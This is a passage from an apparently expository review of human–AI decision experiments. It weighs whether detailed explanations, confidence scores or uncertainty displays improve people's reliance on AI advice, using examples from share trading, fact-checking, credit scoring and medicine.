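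Two 2023 papers by Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues came closer to the astronaut's problem by varying how sure the AI was about each case. Both compared no explanation with three styles of explanation. An "inductive" explanation shows similar past cases, an "abductive" one shows which features of the case influenced the AI's answer, and a "deductive" one gives a rule or a reasoned statement that leads to the answer. If the AI's answer is a full filter, these might be three earlier filter faults, a display that highlights the slow rise in carbon dioxide, and the rule "if carbon dioxide rises slowly, suspect the filter". The styles differ more in kind than in amount of detail, so the main difference in depth is between having an explanation and having none.

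In *Supporting High-Uncertainty Decisions through AI and Logic-Style Explanations* (Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2023), 184 people with little or no trading experience decided whether to buy or sell shares. An AI predicted whether the price would be higher or lower in a week and showed a confidence score, which reflected epistemic uncertainty. The scores ranged from 12% to 55% in low-confidence cases and from 75% to 90% in high-confidence cases. Each person made four decisions, one with each of three explanation styles and one without an explanation.

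The table shows how often people made the right decision. The exact figures are from the paper, and the approximate ones are calculated from its regression results.

| Explanation | Low AI confidence | High AI confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | about 38% |
| Similar past cases (inductive) | about 49% | 43.0% |
| Influence of each feature (abductive) | about 40% | 52.5% |
| Rule (deductive) | about 41% | 50.5% |

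The abductive and deductive explanations helped people when the AI was confident, but people did best without an explanation when it was uncertain. If detail helped more as uncertainty rose, the results would have been the reverse. Cau and colleagues conclude that an interface could hide explanations when the AI's confidence is low.

That advice goes further than the evidence allows. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI was right half the time at both levels of confidence, which meant participants gained nothing by paying attention to the confidence score. They could have been right 50% of the time by tossing a coin, and the best results in the table are barely above that. The puzzling result is that people with no explanation did much worse than chance when the AI was confident.

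The regression results imply that these people accepted about 63% of the AI's wrong predictions and only 39% of its correct ones. With abductive explanations, they accepted about 41% of the wrong predictions and 46% of the correct ones. The price charts in the high-confidence cases may have misled beginners by chance. The study used only 32 cases, eight for each combination of confidence and correctness, so a few misleading charts could have had a large effect.

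The low scores are also hard to interpret. If an AI has a 12% chance of being right about whether a price will rise or fall, the opposite prediction has an 88% chance. Anyone who took such a score literally should have done the opposite of what the AI advised, even though the explanation gave reasons to follow the advice. The astronaut's near tie wouldn't create this conflict, because the assistant's first choice is still slightly more likely than the alternative.

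The other paper, *Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users' Decisions* (Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2023), reports two larger experiments. In one, 659 people each identified one handwritten digit. In the other, 665 people each judged whether one customer review was good, average or bad. The researchers estimated epistemic uncertainty by running the AI many times with random parts of its network switched off and measuring how much its answers varied.

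Participants didn't see this uncertainty and had to infer it from the AI's answer and explanation, which most couldn't do. When the AI was highly uncertain, only about 22% of people who saw an explanation realised that it was.

For the digits, the effect of the explanations depended on the AI's uncertainty. When the AI was certain, inductive and deductive explanations made people less accurate than no explanation. Inductive explanations were especially harmful when the AI was certain and wrong, possibly because an AI that mistakes a 4 for a 9 can display three 9s that look much like it. When the AI was uncertain, no explanation style significantly changed accuracy after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

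Two of the styles compared more favorably with no explanation when the AI was uncertain than when it was certain, as expected if the benefit of detail grows with uncertainty. But the clearest finding is that they did harm when the AI was certain. A designer could avoid that harm by leaving the explanations out, and would still not know whether they help when the AI is uncertain.

For the reviews, the effect of explanations on accuracy didn't depend on uncertainty. When the AI was uncertain, all three styles of explanation made people agree with it more often, multiplying the odds by 2.7 to 5.1. The AI was wrong about half the time by design, so this extra agreement brought no clear gain in accuracy, which is consistent with the persuasion view. For the digits, two of the three styles also raised agreement when the AI was uncertain.

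All these comparisons are doubtful because Cau and colleagues used different digits for each explanation style. Each style had only one digit for every combination of AI certainty, AI correctness and difficulty for people. The finding that inductive explanations did harm when the AI was certain and wrong therefore depends on two digits, while the group without explanations saw digits drawn from all three sets. One or two unusually confusing digits could have produced the interaction. The researchers selected the reviews in the same way.

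A more recent experiment avoids this problem because every group saw the same cases. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims, such as whether a windmill can ever generate as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, participants could open two documents that the AI had used, and then chose whether to use its verdict or do more research.

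All participants saw the AI's certainty as a percentage, calculated from the probabilities it gave to "true" and "false". That figure doesn't separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. One group saw nothing more, a second read reasons for the verdict, and a third read reasons for the AI's level of certainty, such as contradictions between passages in the documents.

The effect of explanations on how often people used the AI's verdict did not differ significantly between high and low certainty. People used the verdict more often when the AI was highly certain (62.6%) than when it was not (46.5%). Explaining the verdict raised use by 1.1 points when certainty was high and by 6.2 points when it was low. Explaining the level of certainty lowered use by 6.6 points when certainty was high and raised it by 1.9 points when it was low. The published p-value for the difference in effect (0.749)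 doesn't match the test statistic beside it, which would give about 0.56, but neither is close to significant.

These differences are also imprecise. With about 70 people in each group and four claims at each level of certainty, the estimated interaction has a margin of error of roughly ±12 points. A very large interaction is therefore unlikely, but the experiment could have missed one of 5 or 10 points.

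The explanations didn't make people better at deciding when to use the AI either. People used a correct verdict or questioned a wrong one 68.7% of the time without an explanation, 68.3% with reasons for the verdict and 69.6% with reasons for the certainty. Warren and colleagues think access to the documents compensated for the differences between explanations. In the group without explanations, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. Explanations may have saved people some reading without changing what they decided.

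### Saying where the uncertainty comes from

Detail can also tell people which kind of uncertainty they face. Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing the Unknown*, tested how this affects reliance in two experiments with 80 people each. Participants estimated the price of a house, saw a price range from an AI and could then revise their estimate. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the middle of the AI's range:

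weight of advice = (revised estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Someone who starts at $200,000, sees a range centred on $300,000 and moves to $250,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5.

In the first experiment, one group learned that the AI's uncertainty came from the natural variability of house prices (aleatoric), and the other that it came from gaps in the AI's knowledge (epistemic). Both groups relied on the AI less as its range widened. Reliance fell somewhat faster in the epistemic group, but the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.08).

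Relying less on wide ranges was sensible, because the researchers had placed the middle of wider ranges further from the true price. But participants may instead have changed their estimates less because a wide range is more likely to include a person's first estimate, and those whose estimate was already inside the range saw less need to change it.

In the second experiment, one group saw only the range, and the other also saw separate ratings for the two kinds of uncertainty, from "very low" to "very high". The average weight of advice was 0.48 with the range alone and 0.45 with the added ratings, not a significant difference. Within the group that saw the ratings, the average fell from 0.88 when both kinds of uncertainty were rated very low to 0.18 when both were rated very high.

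In cases with high or very high uncertainty, Holstein and colleagues found that people who saw the separate ratings rejected the AI's advice more often than those who saw only the range. The difference was significant for aleatoric uncertainty and narrowly missed significance for epistemic uncertainty (p = 0.053). This suggests that the added detail had more effect in very uncertain cases, but the analysis was exploratory and the experiment didn't measure whether people's final estimates were more accurate.

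In the second experiment, people's reliance fell by similar amounts for both kinds of uncertainty, but the clinicians surveyed by LaRocco and colleagues wanted quite different help for each kind. People may therefore care about the source of the uncertainty when they ask for information, but pay attention mainly to its size when they decide how much to rely on a number.

### Comparing the results

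| Study | Design | Uncertainty varied | Explanations compared | Outcome | Did the effect of detail depend on uncertainty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 54 people, 60 decisions each | AI reliability | Answer only, with charts, with charts and confidence | Accepting correct advice | Yes, it helped only at 60% reliability |
| Altintas and colleagues | 609 people, 30 rounds with AI advice | Aleatoric (random demand) | No account of the model to a full one | Adopting good advice | No significant difference |
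| Cau and colleagues, shares | 184 people, 4 decisions each | Epistemic, shown | None or one of three styles | Accuracy | Yes, two styles helped at high confidence |
| Cau and colleagues, digits | 659 people, 1 decision each | Epistemic, not shown | None or one of three styles | Accuracy | Yes, two styles did harm when the AI was certain |
| Cau and colleagues, reviews | 665 people, 1 decision each | Epistemic, not shown | None or one of three styles | Accuracy | No significant difference |
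| Holstein and colleagues, second experiment | 80 people, 16 decisions each | Both kinds, shown | Range only, or range with ratings for each kind | Reliance | Perhaps, with more rejection at high uncertainty |
| Warren and colleagues | 208 people, 8 decisions each | AI certainty, kinds not separated | Certainty only, or certainty with reasons | Using the AI's verdict | No significant difference |

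The three clear interactions differ in direction. Explanations did relatively better with a less dependable AI in the income and digit experiments, and relatively worse with a less confident AI in the share-trading experiment. All three experiments have weaknesses that could account for their results. The income experiment had small groups and a doubtful analysis, the digit experiment used different digits for different explanations, and the share-trading experiment made the AI's confidence useless as a guide. Ceiling effects may also be a cause in the easier tasks.

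The experiments by Altintas and colleagues and by Warren and colleagues are stronger in these respects, and neither found a significant interaction. But both measured how often people followed the AI, which is only indirectly related to accuracy, and both could have missed a moderate interaction.

The strongest argument for detail is that a good explanation helps people notice when an uncertain AI is wrong. None of these experiments reports that explanations significantly increased the rejection of wrong advice when the AI was uncertain. That weakens the argument, although only the fact-checking experiment let people look at further evidence, and none offered evidence as decisive as the astronaut's airflow measurement. On present evidence, designers have no good reason to assume that long explanations are most useful when the AI's confidence is low, or to hide them in those cases.

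### What a decisive test would need

Cau et al. and Warren et al. made the AI right half the time at every level of confidence. This gave them plenty of errors to study, but it penalised participants who sensibly trusted a confident AI more. A better experiment would use a well-calibrated AI whose confidence varies from case to case.

Participants would also need a way to improve on the AI. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which confidence scores didn't improve decisions, because people struggled with the same cases as the AI. One version of the test could let participants make a further measurement, as the astronaut can, and another could give them only the explanation. If detail helped only in the first version, it would be useful because it guides people to new evidence.

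The test would have to separate the AI's uncertainty from the participant's own. In the digit and review experiments, people were much more accurate on cases that other people found easy. Cohen and colleagues found that each additional point of initial confidence on their five-point scale lowered a person's odds of adopting a conflicting AI answer by about 42%. If the AI is uncertain on the same cases that people find hard, researchers can't tell whether detail is useful because the AI is uncertain or because the person is. Asking participants for a first answer and a confidence rating would help separate the two.

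Explanations may also get worse as the AI becomes less certain. Cau and colleagues expected low confidence to produce weak or contradictory explanations. Sun (2026) warns in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that an explanation can be readable and persuasive while misrepresenting how the model reached its answer. Researchers should therefore check before the experiment that the explanations are equally accurate at each level of confidence. Otherwise, they might conclude that people can't use detail under uncertainty when the problem was inaccurate detail.

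Researchers should show every case with each depth of explanation, using different participants for each depth, so that an unusually hard case can't skew the comparison. Their analysis should account for differences between cases as well as between people. They would also need to test the effect of the numbers separately from that of the reasons, and to record time as well as accuracy.

The hardest part of testing this is observing enough errors. Suppose each participant makes 20 decisions in each of the four combinations of explanation (brief or detailed) and AI confidence (low or high), and each decision is about as unpredictable as a coin toss. A study with about 40 participants would then have an 80% chance of detecting that detailed explanations improve accuracy by 10 percentage points more when the AI's confidence is low than when it is high.

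But if the AI is right in 90% of the confident cases and 60% of the uncertain ones, each participant sees only two wrong answers at each level of detail when the AI is confident, and eight when it is uncertain. It would then take about 245 people to detect a 10-point difference between confident and uncertain cases in the effect of detail on how often people reject wrong advice. Both figures assume that everyone benefits equally from detail, so a real experiment would need more people.

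## Is it the stated probability or the reasons that help?

The Advanced explanations in the spacecraft experiment by Dutta and colleagues combined numerical likelihoods with detailed justifications, so either could have produced the benefit. An astronaut can use the probability to judge how far to rely on the assistant's first choice, and the reasons to see what that choice is based on and perhaps what to check.

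### What a probability can and can't do

Suppose a question has two possible answers. The AI is right with probability c on a particular case, and a person working alone would be right with probability h. If their mistakes are unrelated and they disagree, the probability that the AI is right is

c(1 − h) / [c(1 − h) + (1 − c)h],

which is above one half exactly when c is greater than h. She should therefore follow whichever of them is more reliable on that case, and a confidence score helps by telling her c.

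Suppose an AI is right in 95% of cases in one half of its workload and 55% in the other, or 75% overall. A person using it would be right in 70% of cases in each half on her own. If she knows only the AI's overall accuracy, she does best by always following it, which makes her right 75% of the time. If she also sees a confidence score for each case, she can follow the AI when the score is high and use her own judgment when it is low, which raises her accuracy to 82.5%.

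Poor calibration can eliminate this gain. If the AI reports 75% confidence in the cases where it is right only 55% of the time, she keeps following it and her accuracy stays at 75%. A perfectly calibrated score wouldn't help her either if the AI reported 75% for every case, because she couldn't use it to decide when to switch.

The gain also disappears if she knows nothing that the AI doesn't, because she then has no better answer of her own when the warning appears. A score can still help her if she would otherwise reject recommendations that are likely to be right. Suppose she rejects one recommendation in five at random, which makes her accuracy 65%. If a score leads her to make all those rejections in the uncertain half, her accuracy rises to 73%, but she would reach 75% by accepting every recommendation.

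*Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023) reports results that fit this pattern. In its first experiment, 445 people classified individuals from one of three data sets, for example by predicting whether a student would pass a course. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer, and some saw its answer with a picture of its uncertainty. People who saw the picture were more accurate than those who saw only the answer (p = 0.049), but this gain was much smaller than the gain from seeing the answer in the first place. The picture also brought people's confidence closer to their accuracy, without significantly changing how long they took.

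Only two of 150 participants beat the AI when they saw its answer alone, and only seven of 148 did with the uncertainty display. Marusich and colleagues think this was probably because people and the AI had the same information. The display seems to have helped people get closer to the AI's performance more than it helped them correct its mistakes.

The researchers describe their uncertainty estimates as well calibrated, but their main check doesn't establish that. They used the Brier score, the squared difference between a predicted probability and what happened (1 or 0), and found that a score of about 0.25 separated the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. In a two-option task, this is true almost by definition, because the score falls below 0.25 whenever the AI gives the right answer more than a 50% chance. An AI that was 99% sure of every answer, including its mistakes, would pass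 the same check. They also used the correct answers to choose and verify their method, and they warn that it isn't designed for real deployments, where nobody knows those answers in advance.

Earlier experiments suggested that stating the AI's confidence helps people more than giving its reasons. *Why not both?* (Papantonis and Belle, 2025) describes a deception-detection experiment by Lai and Tan (2019). People did best when they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, slightly worse with the answer and the features behind it, and only a little better than the baseline with an explanation but no answer.

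Accounts differ on what another early experiment, by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), found. Papantonis and Belle report that confidence scores improved trust and accuracy more than explanations did, while *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* reports that the scores did not improve decisions. The scores could well have made people trust the AI more selectively without giving them a better answer when the AI was unsure. Papantonis and Belle also report that the explanations didn't help people tell the AI's confident predictions from its unconfident ones.

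A 2022 experiment isolated the role of people's own knowledge. The AI and the person each either always knew the answer or guessed at random, and their joint accuracy improved when their expertise was complementary.

### Adding reasons to the number

Papantonis and Belle then ran their own experiment, in which 112 people predicted whether someone earned more than $100,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about the person, such as age, education and weekly working hours. They gave an answer and a confidence rating, saw the AI's support and then gave a final answer. The AI was right in 75% of cases, about as often as participants were on their own.

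One group saw only the AI's answer, and a second also saw its confidence score. A third group saw both, plus the AI's recall, which is the share of lower earners and the share of higher earners it identifies correctly. A fourth group saw all of this and charts of how much each fact influenced the answer. The table shows how often people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer, and how often their new answer was right.

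| What participants saw | Switched to the AI's answer | Right after switching |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 50% | 70.4% |
| Answer and confidence | 37% | 67.2% |
| Answer, confidence and recall | 45% | 57.8% |
| Answer, confidence, recall and reasons | 34% | 58.5% |

In every group, people who switched between the two options were right more than half the time afterwards, so switching did more good than harm. But there is no sign that more detail helped people choose when to switch. The figures are only descriptive, and the groups were small, at about 28 people each.

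Papantonis and Belle conclude that uncertainty estimates were enough to improve accuracy. Final accuracy supports this, since it was significantly above the AI's 75% in all three groups that saw a confidence score but not in the group that saw only the answer. But when final answers are compared with people's own first answers, the answer-only group improved significantly and by more than any other group. The group that saw only the answer and a confidence score also improved significantly, while the two groups that saw more information did not. Those two groups had been more accurate before they saw any support, which left them less room to improve. The group that saw reasons may have started out more accurate partly because its members had to pass a short test on reading the charts before they could take part.

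The experiment therefore shows clearly that the AI's answer helped, but less clearly that its confidence score did. It also can't rule out a moderate benefit from the reasons, because a comparison of two groups of 28 people who each made 16 decisions would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points even if all participants were equally able.

People improved mainly when they were unsure and the AI was confident, as the comparison of c with h predicts. When the AI was unsure, those who saw reasons did not improve significantly, whether or not they felt sure. When both the person and the AI were confident, the person's accuracy fell significantly, which Papantonis and Belle attribute to either overreliance or information overload. These results do not support the idea that reasons help most when the AI is uncertain, although each participant saw only four cases of each combination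 of human and AI confidence.

The reasons did help people understand the AI. When asked which fact had most influenced the AI's prediction for a particular person, 64.3% of the group with reasons answered correctly, while nobody in the other three groups did. People who had seen reasons were also better at predicting the AI's answer for a new person and at identifying changes that would alter it. But they were no better at judging whether the AI's predictions were correct. That part of the test had only two questions, so it could easily have missed a difference. Still, the result suggests that people can learn how an AI reaches its answers without learning to tell when those answers are wrong.

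Additional information may also have made people pay less attention to the AI's confidence score. Participants who saw only the answer and its confidence rated their reliance on the AI 19.4% higher when it was confident than when it wasn't. In the groups that also saw recall or reasons, reliance hardly changed with the AI's confidence. But trust was 12.3% higher for confident predictions in the group with reasons, compared with 9.6% higher in the group with only the answer and its confidence. Averaged over the four groups, people's own confidence affected their reliance about three times as much as the AI's did.

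Schauer and Schnurr (2025), in *Fostering Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration through Explainable AI and Uncertainty Quantification*, reached a different conclusion about accuracy. People predicted whether applicants had a poor, standard or good credit score. One group saw only the AI's recommendation, and three other groups saw it with an explanation, with uncertainty information, or with both. Only the combination significantly improved accuracy and trust.

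Unlike Papantonis and Belle, Schauer and Schnurr included a group that saw reasons without a stated probability, so they could test the effect of each directly. Before the experiment, they registered a plan to recruit 600 people, 150 in each group. Participants would see six facts about each applicant, and the AI would be right about 71% of the time. Its explanations would show how much each fact contributed to the recommendation. The AI would be certain about half the applicants and uncertain about the other half.

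This design could show whether the combination helps most when the AI is uncertain, but the abstract of the finished study doesn't report that comparison. It also leaves out the final number of participants and the size of any effect.

Finding that only the combination was significant doesn't establish that it was "synergistic", as the abstract describes it. Suppose explanations alone add 2 points to accuracy, uncertainty information alone adds 3, and both together add 5. With a margin of error of 4 points, only the combination would be significant, even though its effect is just the sum of the other two. Schauer and Schnurr planned for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation at a lenient 10% significance level. At the usual 5% level, groups of 150 give the same chance only for differences of about a third of a standard deviation. The study could therefore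 have missed a modest benefit from the number or the reasons alone.

Schauer and Schnurr also report "positive spillover effects". In their plan, participants worked without the AI again after the phase with support, so the phrase presumably means that people who had seen both kinds of information did better on their own afterwards. If so, persuasion can't be the whole explanation, because they no longer had any advice to accept. They may have learned something about credit scores from seeing which facts mattered and how sure the AI was.

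The two studies agree that numbers and reasons can work well together, but differ on whether the number alone is enough. Several earlier experiments suggest that adding either one to the other helps little. Bansal and colleagues found no significant gain in accuracy from adding reasons to a confidence score, and in the income experiment by Wang and colleagues, adding a confidence score to explanatory charts didn't help.

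The number of options may explain the disagreement. In Papantonis and Belle's two-option task, a person who doubts the AI's answer knows what to choose instead. In a three-option task, a person who sees only that the AI is 45% certain of "standard" can't tell whether "poor" or "good" is the better alternative, but a chart showing that heavy debt counts against the applicant suggests "poor". Spacecraft faults usually have more than two possible causes, so reasons could matter more there. No experiment has tested this explanation, and Papantonis and Belle's groups were so small that the conflict may be due to chance.

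### Explaining the doubt instead of the answer

Reasons normally support the AI's answer, which may be why they so often persuade people to accept it. An AI could instead explain why it is unsure. Warren and colleagues compared these two kinds of explanation in their fact-checking experiment, where everyone saw the AI's certainty as a percentage. They kept the two explanations for each claim about equally long, so length can't explain any difference in their effects.

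To explain the AI's certainty, the researchers first identified where the claim and the two evidence documents agreed or conflicted with one another. They then told the language model to describe how each agreement or conflict affected its certainty. To explain the verdict, they told it to justify its answer by citing or summarising the documents. The table shows how participants responded. They rated usefulness on a seven-point scale and could name several sources for one decision.

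| | No explanation | Reasons for the verdict | Reasons for the certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was correct | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Used the verdict when certainty was high | 64.5% | 65.6% | 57.9% |
| Used the verdict when certainty was low | 43.8% | 50.0% | 45.7% |
| Usefulness of explanation, high certainty | 5.07 | 5.43 | 5.15 |
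| Usefulness of explanation, low certainty | 4.33 | 4.80 | 4.81 |
| Based decision on the evidence documents | 67.8% | 71.0% | 64.8% |
| Based decision on the explanation | 34.4% | 61.4% | 59.5% |
| Based decision on the certainty score | 34.8% | 31.0% | 27.1% |

People shown reasons for the verdict used both correct and wrong verdicts slightly more often, while people shown reasons for the certainty used both slightly less often. We would expect this if reasons for the verdict reassure people and reasons for the certainty make them cautious, but neither makes them better at telling correct verdicts from wrong ones. However, the differences are small and could be due to chance. The doctoral thesis by Sun, who worked on the experiment, reprints the study with some further analyses, one of which found no significant difference between the groups in how often people used wrong verdicts (p =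 0.307).

Participants rated the explanations of certainty hardly more useful than no explanation when the AI was confident, but about half a point more useful when it wasn't. This fits the view that detail helps when the AI is uncertain, but Warren and colleagues don't report a test of that difference, and participants rated the explanations of the verdict just as useful in the uncertain cases.

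Participants named the stated probability as a basis for 31.0% of their decisions, compared with 51.8% for the explanation and 67.8% for the evidence documents. Those who read reasons cited the probability less often than those who didn't, which again suggests that reasons can draw attention away from it, though the difference was small.

Participants in every group cited the documents most often, but among those who read reasons for the AI's certainty, the documents' lead over the explanations was not statistically significant (p = 0.241). In early trials, participants judged the claims directly, and they often read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers then asked participants whether they would use the AI's verdict instead, and added a five-minute limit. People who can easily inspect the evidence themselves may have little need for the AI's probability or its reasons.

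According to Sun's additional analysis, people used the AI's verdict in 50% of the decisions where they cited the documents and 64% of those where they didn't. They were also slightly more confident when they had used the documents. People who already doubted the AI had more reason to read the evidence. One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". The difference therefore doesn't prove that reading the evidence made people more sceptical.

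The quality of the explanations may have limited their effect. One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The AI correctly judged this false, with 31% certainty. Its explanation cited a headline denying that a professor had said a windmill would "never generate" that energy, and counted this as a reason for greater certainty. It then counted the words "never generate" in the same headline as a reason for less certainty because they matched the claim's wording, even though the headline didn't support the claim. Some participants found these explanations contradictory and confusing.

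An explanation of doubt is useful only if it identifies a real gap or conflict in the evidence. In the astronaut's case, the assistant could explain that "the readings fit both faults, and there is no airflow measurement." A list of words that raised or lowered the assistant's confidence would not identify such a gap or conflict.

### What readers take a number to mean

A stated probability helps only if readers interpret it correctly. Warren and colleagues told participants that a score of 99% indicated very high confidence that the verdict was correct, and 1% very low confidence. But they derived the score from entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability across the possible verdicts. The paper doesn't give the formula for converting entropy to a percentage. If the researchers subtracted the entropy, as a percentage of its maximum, from 100%, a verdict to which the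 model assigned a probability of about 74% could appear with a certainty of 31%. A reader who took 31% as the chance that the verdict was correct would doubt it far more than the model's probabilities warranted.

The recall figures in Papantonis and Belle's experiment could be misunderstood in a similar way. They showed that the AI correctly identified 91% of people earning less than $100,000 but did much worse with those earning more. When the AI was confident and people were unsure, those who saw these figures switched to the AI's answer 89% of the time if it was "less than $100,000" and 41% of the time if it was "more than $100,000". People who saw only the answer and its confidence switched 60% and 57% of the time, respectively.

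To decide whether to accept an answer, however, people need to know how often the AI is right when it gives that answer, and recall can be a misleading guide to this. Suppose 100 of 200 people earn more than $100,000, and the AI classifies 75% of the 200 correctly, including 91 of the 100 lower earners. It must then classify 59 of the 100 higher earners correctly. It says "more than $100,000" 68 times and is right 59 times, or 87%. It says "less than $100,000" 132 times and is right 91 times, or 69%. "More than $100,000" is therefore the safer answer to accept, even though the AI's recall is lower for higher earners.

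If the cases in the experiment were like this, the recall figures steered people towards the AI's less reliable answers. That would help explain why only 57.8% of switches led to the right answer among people who saw the figures, compared with 67.2% among those who saw the confidence score without them. This is only a possible explanation, because the figures Papantonis and Belle displayed may have come from a different mix of cases. But an accurate number can mislead people if it measures something other than what they need to know.

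Designers can also replace numbers with pictures or colours. In a second experiment, Marusich and colleagues showed 600 people either a single probability or a range of probabilities, drawn as a needle on a scale or as a plot made of dots. The range gave people more information about the AI's uncertainty, but neither the range nor the type of drawing significantly affected the accuracy of their decisions.

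*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt, 2026) compared decimal numbers with traffic lights. In the study, 104 people had to choose the right reply to customers' emails from eight templates, which an AI had ranked by how well they fitted. Half saw a decimal score for each template, and the others saw a green, yellow or red light. For two of the ten emails, the AI's first choice was wrong and its second was right.

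| Scores of the AI's first and second choices | Correct with decimals | Correct with traffic lights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.24 | 96% | 84% |
| 0.57 and 0.43 | 66% | 88% |

For the email in the first row, the wrong template had a yellow light and the right one had a red light, which may have discouraged people from choosing the right one. For the email in the second row, both templates had yellow lights. Markus and colleagues suggest that participants had to decide for themselves when the lights matched, whereas the decimals always made one option look best.

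This matters for the astronaut because "Filter 52%, fan 48%" also puts one fault first. If she picks the larger number, she is treating a near tie as a recommendation. Two yellow lights would show more clearly that she needs to look further, but they would hide the difference between 52–48 and 60–40, which could matter when one repair takes much longer than the other.

The evidence for this is weak. It comes from two emails with different contents, and the paper is inconsistent about which email belongs in the first row. The researchers compared the formats on nine emails, and none of the differences would remain significant after a standard correction for that many tests. Across all ten emails, accuracy was almost the same, at 92% with decimals and 91% with lights. Both groups saw uncertainty information, so the experiment can't show whether either format was better than none.

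The lights didn't make the work feel easier either. Average workload was 31.9 out of 100 with lights and 27.3 with decimals, but the difference was not significant. A simpler display can give people more to think through if it removes information they would have used.

### Telling people when to trust themselves

A person can use a confidence score to estimate how reliable the AI is on a case, but she also needs to know how reliable she is herself. People can misjudge their own reliability, and neither the AI's probability nor the reasons for its answer will necessarily correct them.

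Schäfer, Sipos and Müller-Birn (2025), in *The AI is uncertain, so am I. What now?*, tested a display of the AI's uncertainty with and without guidance on the capabilities of people and of the AI. The display alone didn't improve decisions or people's understanding of the AI any more than showing only its recommendations. With the guidance, people were significantly better at relying on themselves when they should, and overall performance improved "to some extent".

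This result suggests that the uncertainty display failed when shown alone because people didn't know what to do with the warning. It also fits the comparison between c and h. If people don't know whether they are likely to do better than the AI, they can't tell whether a score of 55% is a reason to overrule it.

In exploratory analyses by Schäfer and colleagues, performance seemed to depend on how uncertain the task was and on the difficulty and type of case, but not on people's skill with numbers or their familiarity with the uncertainty display. This makes it less likely that the display failed simply because people couldn't read it. The abstract doesn't give effect sizes, and its phrase "to some extent" suggests that overall performance improved less consistently than self-reliance.

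For the astronaut, such guidance could be as short as "The assistant can't see the filter. If you can inspect it, trust what you see over a 52% diagnosis." This makes the 52% useful to her by telling her that she can find out something the assistant doesn't know. It is neither a probability nor a reason to believe the filter is full.

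## Do expertise and time pressure change the answer?

Most of the people who judged used cars, mazes or handwritten digits in these experiments had no training in the task, lost little by being wrong and could usually take their time. An astronaut has practised on her life-support system for years, and she has to act before the air becomes dangerous.

Her training could make a detailed explanation more useful, because she knows which readings matter and may notice if the assistant has ignored one. But it could also make it less useful, since she already knows most of what it would contain.

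The formula for the value of a check, q·(1 − p)·L, can represent both possibilities. Suppose a novice has a 10% chance of noticing a wrong diagnosis if she reads the explanation and no chance otherwise. In the near tie, reading the explanation saves her 0.96 minutes on average, before counting the reading time. If an expert would notice the error 50% of the time with the explanation and 45% of the time from the readings alone, the explanation saves her only 0.05 × 0.48 × 20 = 0.48 minutes. Expertise therefore makes an explanation more valuable only if the explanation contains something the expert would otherwise have missed.

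### Doctors and the evidence behind AI advice

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant examined 80 X-rays, and an AI suggested a single finding for each one, such as pneumonia. The AI was right 70% of the time. Participants saw 20 X-rays without an explanation, 20 with a written explanation, 20 with a heatmap of the areas that most influenced the AI, and 20 with both.

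Written explanations led to significant overreliance. Adding a heatmap reduced it, and the combination was the most useful of the three kinds of explanation. This fits the view that explanations help when they make checking easier, since the text names a sign of disease and the heatmap shows the reader where to look for it. The wording may also have contributed to the overreliance, because the AI had learned to write its explanations from real radiology reports and they probably sounded like a colleague's.

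Three radiologists rated how factually correct each explanation was, separately from whether the AI's suggestion was right. Explanations improved participants' performance when their correctness matched that of the suggestion and harmed it otherwise. In one case, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, and an explanation that the radiologists rated highly misled participants into agreeing. In another, the AI's suggestion was right, but an inaccurate explanation made participants less accurate than they were without one. The astronaut could be misled in the same way if the fan is at fault but the assistant blames the filter and cites only accurate readings.

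*AI Consilium* (2026) describes two other experiments with similar results. Jabbour and colleagues found that systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and that visual explanations did not eliminate the harm. Umerenkov and colleagues found that explanations written by a language model made physicians agree more often with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained errors.

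*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 dermatology physicians on 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with the sources it cited, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

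| Situation | At least one source seemed supportive | No source seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: switched to the AI's answer | 76.9% | 34.0% |
| Physician right, AI wrong: kept their own answer | 34.8% | 92.0% |

Physicians relied on supportive sources, which were a helpful clue to whether the AI was right. The AI was right 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians who rated a question found a supportive source, compared with 65.8% otherwise. But when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases.

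These figures don't prove that the sources changed anyone's mind. A physician who already found the AI's answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously, and no group saw the answers without sources. Overreliance was also the less common mistake. Physicians abandoned a right answer 17 times when the AI was wrong, but failed to adopt the AI's right answer 61 times when they were wrong themselves.

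*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) tested a system with several levels of explanation on practising clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics. They reported a lower workload and more confidence in their diagnoses than with a baseline, but they were only about as accurate.

### One recommendation or several options

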